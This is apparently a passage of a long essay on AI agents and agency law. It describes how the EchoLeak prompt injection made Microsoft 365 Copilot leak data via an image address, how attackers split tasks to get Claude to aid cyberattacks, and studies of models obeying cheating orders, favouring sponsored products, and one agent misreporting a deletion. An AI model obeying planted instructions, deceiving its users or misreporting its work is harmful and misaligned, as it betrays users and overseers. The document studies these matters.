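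The same is true of ordinary mistakes. Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks, and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading a new rule. About ten will get it wrong, and it is practically impossible that they all will. Now suppose the company instead has 1,000 identical copies of a machine agent, which all read the rule the same way, and there is a 1% chance that this reading is wrong. The expected number of errors is still ten, but either none of the copies gets it wrong or all of them do, and a company that could absorb ten errors might not survive 1,000.

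Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then counted about 20 violations, several after Waymo had already changed the software to prevent them. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus may be impatient or distracted, and a fine might make him more careful. The cars had no such motive, and because they shared the same software, each violation was evidence about the whole fleet.

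A shared fault is easy to miss in a single incident, so somebody has to collect the reports and compare them. The remedy is to correct every copy, and a company can reduce the risk of spreading a new mistake by installing the new version in a few vehicles first.

### Orders from outsiders

Outsiders can also make a machine agent work against its principal. They usually corrupt a human agent through bribery or deception. Most machines have no interests that a bribe could appeal to, so deceiving them is easier. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. A language model receives its principal's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are orders. A human secretary might believe a forged letter from her employer, but she would be unlikely to obey a command in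 a stranger's letter that she had only been asked to summarise.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed such a weakness, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An attacker could send the user an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. When the user later asked a related question, the assistant could retrieve the email along with confidential material and put some of that material into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The user's software would then request the image, sending the material to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

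When an attacker uses a malicious email to make an assistant leak confidential data, the intention behind the leak is the attacker's. The user sees nothing unusual at the time, though the email and network records may later show what happened. Incentives would not prevent the leak, because the assistant is not disloyal. The attack requires an assistant that can read a stranger's text, reach confidential files and send data out. The principal can block it by removing any one of these abilities, but that makes the assistant less useful.

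### Orders that a person would refuse

Sometimes the principal orders the agent to do harm, and a human agent may refuse because he would feel guilty. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether machines would refuse too, and whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. The paper reports 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

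The basic task was to report ten rolls of a die. Participants earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and ten reported sixes earned 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways:

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
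|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported the rolls | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let everyone outside the no-machine group choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar. The machines in both experiments were simple programs that followed participants' instructions, so the differences come from the people.

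The figure of 15% depends partly on how the researchers counted. They classed every setting short of full accuracy as cheating, and someone might move the dial one notch without thinking of it as a lie. But according to the institute's summary, between a third and a half of the people with the dial cheated as much as they could. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead.

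In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. They reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear evidence that they asked for more from the machine than from the human. Another 975 people then acted as agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions. People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and people in 42%.

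Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. GPT-4 obeyed 61% of the orders to cheat fully, while people obeyed 26%. In this game, people did ask for slightly more dishonesty from machines, wanting a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a person to declare 85.0%.

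The researchers also tested three guardrails, short messages meant to discourage cheating. One reminded the model that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. Another pointed out that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting under any circumstances. They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds a deployer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message.

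Without a guardrail, Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98%. (The GPT-4 figure differs from the earlier one because the researchers used different instructions and sampled the model more often.) GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the guardrails. The other three models still cheated in most cases unless the outright prohibition came at the end of the user's message. In the tax game, the milder messages also worked in that position, except with Llama.

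A deployer could add such a prohibition automatically, but would have to foresee each kind of cheating and prohibit it separately. General appeals to integrity would be far easier to use, but they were much less reliable.

All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. However, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) describes tests of more recent agents in simulated businesses, where they could send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. The agents did not reliably comply with EU law on AI and data protection, even when instructed to.

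A model that would refuse a harmful request may carry it out if the purpose is disguised. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers had told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing and had split the work into small tasks that looked harmless.

In all these cases, the principal intends the misbehaviour. The machine makes it easier because it lacks the guilt or fear that leads some people to refuse. The order itself is often the best evidence of the principal's intention, since the principal may have typed it into a system that keeps records.

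### Why vague goals make cheating easier

A vague written order is poor evidence of what the person who gave it intended. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they dislike seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit, instead of spelling out the lie in a rule to report every 1 as a 6, leaves the lie to the machine and can say afterwards that he never asked for it. One participant, quoted by Scientific American, told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

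People also drop hints to human subordinates, but an employee might ask what the boss means or later describe the conversation in court. A boss also can't instruct a person by setting a dial to "maximize profit". Participants cheated far more when they used the dial than when they wrote instructions in words, so the design of the controls may matter more than whether the agent is a machine.

In two examples from Köbis and colleagues, businesses gave software similarly vague goals and did not need to tell it to cheat. A ride-sharing algorithm designed to maximise profit prompted drivers to relocate, which created an artificial shortage and raised fares. The seller of rent-setting software promoted it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price".

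Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports more cooperation when people delegated their choices in a game where players try to avoid a shared loss. The die-roll task rewarded dishonesty and had no visible victim, so its results may overstate the danger of delegation in settings where people gain from being trustworthy.

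Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let principals claim ignorance of what the machine will do, and always giving people the option to do a task themselves. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves in future.

### Opacity as cover for human choices

The dial let participants hide a choice from themselves as much as from others, and companies and public agencies can hide larger choices inside an algorithm. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats the people who design and deploy decision-making systems as agents and the public as their principal. The public sees who got a loan or a job, but not how much effort went into getting the decisions right or which mistakes the designers chose to tolerate.

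Cofone and Strandburg argue that automating a decision doesn't remove human self-interest but moves human discretion to an earlier stage, when someone chooses the data, the objective and the supplier. Amazon once built a system to screen job applicants and trained it on the company's hiring history. Amazon's managers had favoured men, and the system then put women at a disadvantage. Training the system on that history moved the bias from many separate hiring decisions to a single design decision.

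Designers may also choose which errors a system makes. Suppose two systems advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial, and each makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases. One wrongly releases 100 people and wrongly detains 100, while the other wrongly releases 20 and wrongly detains 180. They are equally accurate, but officials may prefer the second because a released defendant who commits a crime makes the news, whereas a needless detention usually doesn't. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a lender uses a model that understates risk so that the lender can borrow more.

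Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would let applicants game the system or would reveal trade secrets to competitors. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both dangers can be real, but point out that an organisation with something to hide has reason to exaggerate them. Technical complexity can also serve as an excuse for secrecy. Even if nobody can explain a model's individual decisions, its owner can still disclose what it was trained on and what objective its designers chose.

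Cofone and Strandburg would treat lopsided errors as a warning sign. If a system makes far more mistakes in one direction than the other, or far more about one social group, they would have a court or regulator presume that the organisation must disclose more. The organisation could rebut this presumption, which matters because lopsided errors can have a legitimate explanation. A cancer test, for instance, should produce more false alarms than missed tumours. The regulator would also need to know what the errors are, and these can be hard to measure, since a bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

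Cofone and Strandburg also stretch the term "agent" when they describe private companies as agents of the public. A bank's loan applicants did not appoint it and can't give it instructions, so it is not their agent in law. Cofone and Strandburg reply that laws against discrimination already require companies to serve some public purposes when they make decisions such as whether to lend. Their proposal depends only on that duty and the gap in information. Companies also would not have to publish everything, since they could show sensitive details to an oversight body and keep them from applicants and competitors.

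## Who is the principal and who answers for the harm

When someone asks an AI agent to find her a cheap flight, she chooses the task, but several companies have already influenced how the agent will carry it out, and some of them may gain from a result that is worse for her. She will probably assume that the agent works for her, whereas a loan applicant knows that the bank's software works for the bank.

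### Shadow principals

An AI agent often reaches its user through a chain of companies. One trains the model, another may run it on its servers, and a third adds tools and standing instructions. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this breaks the structure agency law relies on, in which each agent answers to an identifiable principal. The user can't see or change most of the instructions that steer her agent.

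When instructions conflict, the user's tend to come last. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) cites the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, under which a model should obey the platform first, then the developer and then the user. This order makes sense because safety rules would be useless if any user could cancel them, but it also lets a company put its commercial interests above the user's.

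Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms, advertisers and others whose aims an agent may serve without its user's knowledge. They expect advertisers to become more interested in paying to influence agents, because advertisers now pay websites for human attention, which loses its value if agents do the browsing. Stocker and Lehr also point out that the better an agent serves its user, the more she will trust it, and the more damage it can do if it stops serving her.

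A 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, cited by Cheong and colleagues, already provides some evidence of divided loyalty. It examined 23 language models that gave shopping recommendations, and most favoured sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Models also promoted payday loans when given standing instructions to do so.

Riedl and Desai give an example of how little the user might notice. A shopper wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that deployed the agent has a deal with that seller. She got what she asked for within her budget, so she has no apparent reason to complain, but she paid $25 more than she needed to. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. An agent might also choose the more expensive seller for a non-commercial reason, such as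 the seller's commitment to animal welfare, if the developer had trained the agent to value that.

Human agents can also have more than one principal. A travel agency clerk follows both her employer's rules and the customer's wishes, and American law lets an agent serve principals with conflicting interests if all of them give informed consent. A machine agent is unusual in how little its user knows about its other principals. The user has probably accepted some terms of service, but *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' paper, notes that users of dominant platforms consent to such terms without any real bargaining power.

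### Loyalty to the user and disclosure to outsiders

Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal to the user, except where loyalty would mean breaking the law. Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that these goals don't cover conflicts of interest, because the agent that spent $450 was helpful and did no obvious harm.

Cheong and colleagues doubt that undivided loyalty is possible or even desirable. An agent that ignored its developer's safety rules to please its user would be the "AI henchman" that O'Keefe and colleagues warned about. Riedl and Desai's exception for illegal acts deals with part of this objection, but it doesn't cover lawful requests that a developer has good reason to refuse. Somebody would also have to decide whether each of the developer's rules protects the public or the developer's revenue.

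An agent also has to know who its principal is. Cheong and colleagues describe tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents handed over 124 emails, some containing bank details and medical records, after a stranger said the request was urgent. In another test, an impostor gained administrator powers just by copying the owner's display name. A human assistant can fall for the same tricks, but one who has worked for someone for a year usually recognizes that person's voice.

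The duty to keep the principal informed is difficult for a different reason, which is that an agent's reports and estimates can be wrong. One agent in those tests told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but it had removed them from a memory file while they remained in the text of the current session. Agents are also poor at predicting what a job will cost. Research cited by Cheong and colleagues found that a model's token use on the same coding task varied as much as thirtyfold between runs. These are failures of particular systems, and later ones may do better. Cheong and colleagues' point about the duty of care is less likely to date quickly. Courts judge a broker by what a competent broker would have done, and no profession has yet established what a competent AI agent would do.

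Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. If an agent reveals whom she represents and has authority to make the deal, the contract is between her principal and the outsider, and she is not a party to it. If she conceals her principal, the outsider can hold her personally to the contract. Desai and Riedl explain that this liability gives her a reason to disclose her principal, so that a seller can check whether the real buyer can pay.

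Nobody can hold software to a contract. Riedl and Desai worry that someone could send out an agent to make risky deals anonymously, then disown the ones that go badly. They compare this with bots that reserve restaurant tables for resale. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and no one to charge. Riedl and Desai are less concerned about ordinary online purchases, because the seller collects payment details before accepting the order.

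### Authority and electronic agents

Whether a principal must honour an agent's deal depends on the agent's authority. The law recognises two main kinds. Actual authority is what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words and conduct. Apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, as long as the belief comes from something the principal said or did. A company that gives someone the title of purchasing manager may have to honour her contracts even if it privately told her not to sign any.

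Actual authority covers more than the literal instruction. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. They think he probably had authority because the matter was urgent and nobody mentioned the price. In Riedl and Desai's version, the boss sets a limit of $100, and an assistant who spends $150 may owe her the extra $50. A court could apply the same test to software by asking how a reasonable assistant would have understood the instructions, without asking what the software believes.

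The law on electronic contracts avoids the question of authority. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to begin or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step, and confirms that such programs can form contracts. The word "agent" is misleading, because the act treats the program as its user's tool. A federal statute similarly upholds contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Neither statute clearly settles what happens when a program acts against its user's instructions.

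The uniform act's rule about mistakes protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering 100 books instead of 10, if the program gave her no chance to correct it. It is unclear whether someone whose own program makes the mistake can rely on this rule.

### An agent that overspends

Suppose a restaurant tells an employee to buy an oven for at most 5,000. She orders one for 8,000 that turns out to be worth only 5,000.

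If the restaurant has made her its purchasing manager and the seller knows nothing of the limit, she has apparent authority. The restaurant must pay the 8,000, but it can claim its loss of 3,000 from her because she exceeded her actual authority. (If the oven had been worth 7,000, the loss would have been only 1,000.)

Now suppose the employee is a waiter, and the restaurant has done nothing to suggest to the seller that the waiter may buy equipment at that price. The seller took the waiter's word for it. The restaurant can refuse the oven. The seller is left with an oven worth 5,000 instead of a payment of 8,000, and can claim the difference from the waiter, who implied that he had authority when he didn't. If the restaurant learned the price and kept the oven anyway, it would have adopted the contract and would owe the full 8,000.

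In principle, then, the employee bears the loss of 3,000 in both cases, but she may not have the money, and her employer may prefer to dismiss her or forget about it.

Suppose the restaurant instead uses a purchasing program that costs 20 a month. The restaurant connects the program to its account with the seller, enters its payment details and sets the same limit. The program orders the same oven for 8,000. A court would very probably hold the restaurant to the order, because it came through the restaurant's own account from a program the restaurant chose to use. The restaurant is again 3,000 worse off, but it has no employee to claim from.

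The restaurant could try to recover its loss from the developer. According to Desai and Riedl, companies that offer AI agents will probably disclaim perfect operation in their terms of service, as software companies do now. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that providers often cap their liability and require customers to go to arbitration. If the cap were a year's fees, the restaurant could recover at most 240 and would bear the other 2,760. A tort claim would probably not help, because American courts generally don't let the buyer of a defective product recover purely financial losses in tort.

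The restaurant could also ask a court to cancel the purchase as a mistake, but it would usually have to show that the seller knew or should have known about the mistake. This is hard to show when the seller also uses software. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore caused a trader's program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but the Singapore Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether the trader knew of the mistake, the court considered what the programmer who wrote the trader's software knew. He had not foreseen that anyone would trade at those prices by mistake, so the contracts stood.

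Riedl and Desai are more optimistic because a card company can often reverse a payment that the customer says was outside the agent's authority. A reversal may spare the restaurant the loss, but it moves that loss to the seller, who did nothing wrong. The card company may also refuse, because federal protection against unauthorised card use does not cover a purchase by someone with apparent authority, and the restaurant itself gave the program its card.

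If the order doesn't bind the restaurant, the seller has the problem instead. This could happen if the program ordered from an unfamiliar address and the seller relied only on its statement that it was buying for the restaurant. A court might still treat the order as the restaurant's own if it regarded the program strictly as a tool. But if the court applied the rules of authority, the restaurant could refuse the order, and the seller couldn't sue the program as it could sue a waiter who ordered without authority.

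| Outcome | When the agent is an employee | When the agent is software |
|---|---|---|
| The order binds the restaurant | The restaurant can claim 3,000 from the employee | The restaurant can claim up to 240 from the developer and bears at least 2,760 |
| The order does not bind the restaurant | The seller can claim 3,000 from the employee | The seller bears 3,000, unless it can show that the developer was also at fault |

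A payment card with a limit of 5,000 would have prevented the purchase. Riedl and Desai rely heavily on technical barriers like this, which are more dependable than an employee's fear of a lawsuit. They admit that such barriers don't help when an agent negotiates or makes promises before it reaches the payment stage. A program that accepted an emailed quotation for 8,000, with payment due after delivery, would commit the restaurant before the card limit applied.

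### Vicarious liability when there is no employee

Agents also injure people who never agreed to deal with them. An employer's vicarious liability for what employees do at work gives the victim a second, usually richer, defendant. But the employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a wrong. Software can't commit a wrong in law, so its user can't be vicariously liable for what it does unless courts judge its conduct as if a person had done it.

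A principal can still be liable for its own carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) divides this carelessness into negligent selection and negligent supervision of the agent. If a company's agent recruits other agents to do parts of the job, Gabison and Xian think a bad choice among them would count as negligent supervision by the company. A victim has to prove carelessness in either case, as the cyclist would have to if the delivery company had replaced its driver with software.

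Some scholars would make the provider of an AI agent liable as if it were the agent's employer. Cheong and colleagues think the doctrine fits badly, because courts decide whether an act fell within the scope of employment partly by asking about human failings and private motives, which software doesn't have. But the test exists mainly to excuse employers when employees act for themselves. If a machine hardly ever does that, the provider will nearly always have to pay. *Agents Aren't Agents* drew roughly this conclusion, which is more useful to victims than saying that the doctrine doesn't fit.

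### What courts have decided so far

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on a company's responsibility for information its software gives customers. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for travel to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused his claim because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

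The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports the tribunal's finding that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and treated it as part of the airline's website.

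Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) says the ruling incrementally develops existing law on automated tools. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. It also rested on negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have won.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that Workday supplies to employers to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it from 2017 onwards and got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

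American laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be liable as an agent if, as the plaintiff Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. The court found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a function to software from delegating it to a person. But the agent in this ruling is Workday, which has the money and lawyers to answer a lawsuit, rather than the software.

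At the hearing, the court asked Workday to consider a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know the tool does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. The court concluded that apparently nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

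In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over from across the country join the age discrimination claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The claim requires proof that the screening disproportionately harmed older applicants, but not proof of intent. Workday argues that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring such a claim, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere agree. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal on this point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. By then no court had decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. In June the judge had made the applicants' case harder to prove by ruling that attorney-client privilege let Workday keep its bias-testing data confidential.

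Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including claims that treated the app as a product with a defective design. The judge declined to hold at that stage that the chatbots' words were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will decide in this case whether the design was defective.

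None of these systems was the kind of autonomous agent that might buy an oven. The closest decision is the appeals court's narrow August 2026 ruling on website access, mentioned earlier. It leaves open who should pay when an agent departs from its user's instructions.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. We normally blame a machine's operator or manufacturer because one of them knew how it would behave and could control it. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, neither may be able to predict or control what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

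The purchasing program seems to fit this description. The restaurant gave it a clear limit, the developer may have tested it thoroughly, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that it would ignore the limit that day.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the human nearest to it can absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system's reputation and its maker. One example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing readings, and they stalled the plane. Many people blamed pilot error, but years of reliable automation had given the pilots little practice at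 flying by hand in those conditions.

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car is a less clear case. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her more than five seconds earlier but did not identify her as a pedestrian crossing its path. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers. The driver could probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road, so she was more than a scapegoat. But the failure involved the whole company, and prosecutors charged only her. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

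Users of AI agents could end up in a similar position. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that a provider can make users approve what an agent does and then present any harm as the user's own decision. Approval sometimes gives users real control. If the purchasing program had asked the restaurant to confirm a payment of 8,000, a manager who clicked "yes" would have little to complain about. But someone who has to approve 200 routine actions a day will soon stop reading them. Holding her responsible is reasonable only if she had enough information and time to spot the problem and could have stopped it.

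### Gaps as choices about liability

The usual reply to Matthias is that courts can make someone pay for the harm without finding that anyone controlled the machine. Employers pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and manufacturers can be liable for defects even if they took all reasonable care. If a person harmed by a machine goes without compensation, that is because legislators, courts or the parties to a contract have placed the loss on the victim.

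The hypothetical case in *Mobley* illustrates this. Nobody would be liable for the vendor's deliberate discrimination on Workday's reading of the word "agent", but the vendor would be liable on the court's reading, even though the software and everyone's knowledge of it are the same. Similarly, the restaurant bears 2,760 of its loss because the law lets the developer cap its liability at 240. If courts refused to enforce such a cap when a program exceeds an explicit spending limit, the developer would bear the whole 3,000.

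Gabison and Xian give an economic reason for holding the provider liable, which is that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Users often can't tell whether an agent has a defect, and usually can't repair one they find. Suppose the program overspends by 3,000 once in every 1,000 purchases. A liable developer would expect to pay 3 per purchase, and would have a reason to fix the fault if that cost less. It could also add the 3 to its price, spreading the loss across its customers instead of leaving it with one restaurant.

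Providers object that they can't foresee everything customers will do with an agent, and so can't estimate the risk. In theory, a contract could address this by making the provider liable for some uses and not others. This works better for a large company with its own lawyers than for a restaurant that has to accept standard terms, and it doesn't help the cyclist, who has no contract with anyone.

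Liability rules are better at settling who pays than who is to blame. A developer may have to pay under such a rule without having done anything wrong, and a bereaved family may want someone to admit fault. Matthias was concerned with moral responsibility as well as compensation, and his argument is harder to answer there. It is still weaker than it first appears, because it considers only the moment when the machine acts. Someone decided earlier to release a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict, and to let it spend money or drive on public roads. That person can be blamed if the decision was reckless, even though nobody foresaw the particular accident.

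## Rules for human agents and rules for machine agents

The people who decide to release a machine agent have salaries, careers and freedom to lose, and regulators have long experience of disciplining such people. The usual tools for this include licences, fiduciary duties, clawback of pay and personal penalties. Each depends on something that a machine agent may lack.

### Tools for human agents

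A licensing exam keeps out some people who lack the skill, and the threat of losing the licence deters those who have the skill from misusing it. If a licence lets a financial adviser earn 50,000 a year more than she could in other work, and she has ten years left before retirement, losing it would cost her 500,000, ignoring interest. A 5% chance of losing it therefore outweighs the gain from any fraud worth less than 25,000. An exam could work at least as well for a machine, because every copy of the same version has the same skills. But the threat of losing a licence works only on an agent that values its future earnings. Banning a model would still cost its developer money, so a licence could discipline the firm.

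A fiduciary duty forbids a financial adviser to recommend a fund for the sake of a commission, unless the client knows and agrees. The duty is meant for someone who has interests of her own to restrain and who understands loyalty well enough to apply it to situations nobody listed in advance. A language model may be closer to having that understanding than to having interests of its own. When an AI shopping agent favours sponsored products, the commission goes to a company, so a duty of loyalty would do more good if it applied to that company rather than to the agent.

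Clawback works only if the agent wants money and still has some. Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, listed companies must recover bonuses that executives received because of errors in the accounts, even if the executives were not at fault. An executive who received 300,000, but would have received 200,000 on the corrected figures, must return 100,000. A machine has no bonus to return, but the executives who approve its release may well have one, and the logic of clawback is not limited to accounting errors.

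Personal penalties work through fear, and they often require proof of a guilty mind. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report faces up to 20 years in prison. Prison is useful here because the executive has to serve the sentence personally, whereas the company can pay a fine for him. It does little about an executive who deliberately avoided finding out what was going on.

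### Whose interests the agent should serve

Kolt would not try to adapt these tools to machines, and proposes three principles for governing machine agents instead: inclusivity, visibility and liability.

Inclusivity means that an agent should consider other people's interests as well as its user's. An agent that runs an online shop purely for its owner's benefit might charge some customers unfair prices or buy from suppliers that badly damage the environment. Kolt's legal model is the trustee, who may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially. Kolt points out that asking every principal to consent instead is unworkable for a system with millions of users. Even when one buyer and one seller negotiate through agents from the same company, it isn't obvious what the company owes either of them.

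This principle treats the machine as an agent that can weigh competing interests and leaves people to choose the weights, but Kolt does not say how. Until somebody sets out how to choose them, a developer could cite the public interest whenever it wanted its agent to depart from the user's wishes, and the user would find it hard to tell whether the developer was acting for the public or for itself.

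### Identifiers and logs

Visibility requires less agreement about values. Kolt draws on proposals by Alan Chan and colleagues for activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers showing that an AI agent is involved in an activity. If the identifier also named the user, the seller who received an order for an 8,000 oven from an unfamiliar address could check with the restaurant before shipping it. Arbel and colleagues describe this kind of identifier as a "thin" identity.

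The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets different duties for different uses of AI, requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A seller would learn that the buyer was a program, but not whose program it was. Fuller identifiers could show this, but fraudsters would omit them unless sellers and banks refused to deal with unidentified agents, and the identifiers might let sellers track honest users from one purchase to the next.

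The AI Act also requires "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and assessing borrowers, to record events automatically. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Logs are useful whether one regards the machine as a tool or an agent, and they can show which of the people involved made a mistake.

These logs can be too long for a person to keep up with. Kolt cites a warning by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues that agents may write thousands of words of reasoning for each action. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and writes 2,000 words before each. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need almost 27 hours to read one day's log. Logs are therefore more useful for explaining an accident afterwards than for preventing it, unless another program reads them first. Kolt also mentions a proposal to give outside auditors access to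 the models, including their code and training data.

### Human oversight

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, at least two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Providers must keep monitoring their systems after sale and report serious incidents.

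Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. That May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules.

Lawmakers who require a human overseer treat the machine as an instrument and rely on a person to control it. The overseer may take the blame for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing, as in Elish's crumple zones. The requirement that overseers have training and authority reduces that danger, but it doesn't give them more time. A recruiter who has to check 400 rejected applications in a day has little more than a minute for each.

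The Act's categories also fit general-purpose agents poorly, because the same agent might book flights and rank job applicants. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed articles, found only one formal framework written specifically for AI agents, which Singapore released in January 2026. It noted that neither the EU nor the United States had one.

### Testing before release

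American legislators have concentrated on the most powerful models and the few companies that build them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws put duties on developers, but they also cover the machine's behaviour. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the laws' definitions of a critical safety incident include a model using deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. A draft federal bill of June 2026 left out this kind of incident.

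The penalties under these state laws are small. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the laws cap total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million, while the June draft would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Violating an emergency order against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk would carry a maximum penalty of $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability if the violation is wilful (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

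Suppose a developer gains $50 million by breaking the rules for 30 days. The state caps would hardly matter, and the June draft's maximum penalty of $30 million would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. If the developer spent those 30 days defying an emergency order, the July bill's maximum would be $300 million, which would outweigh the gain if the chance of detection were above one in six.

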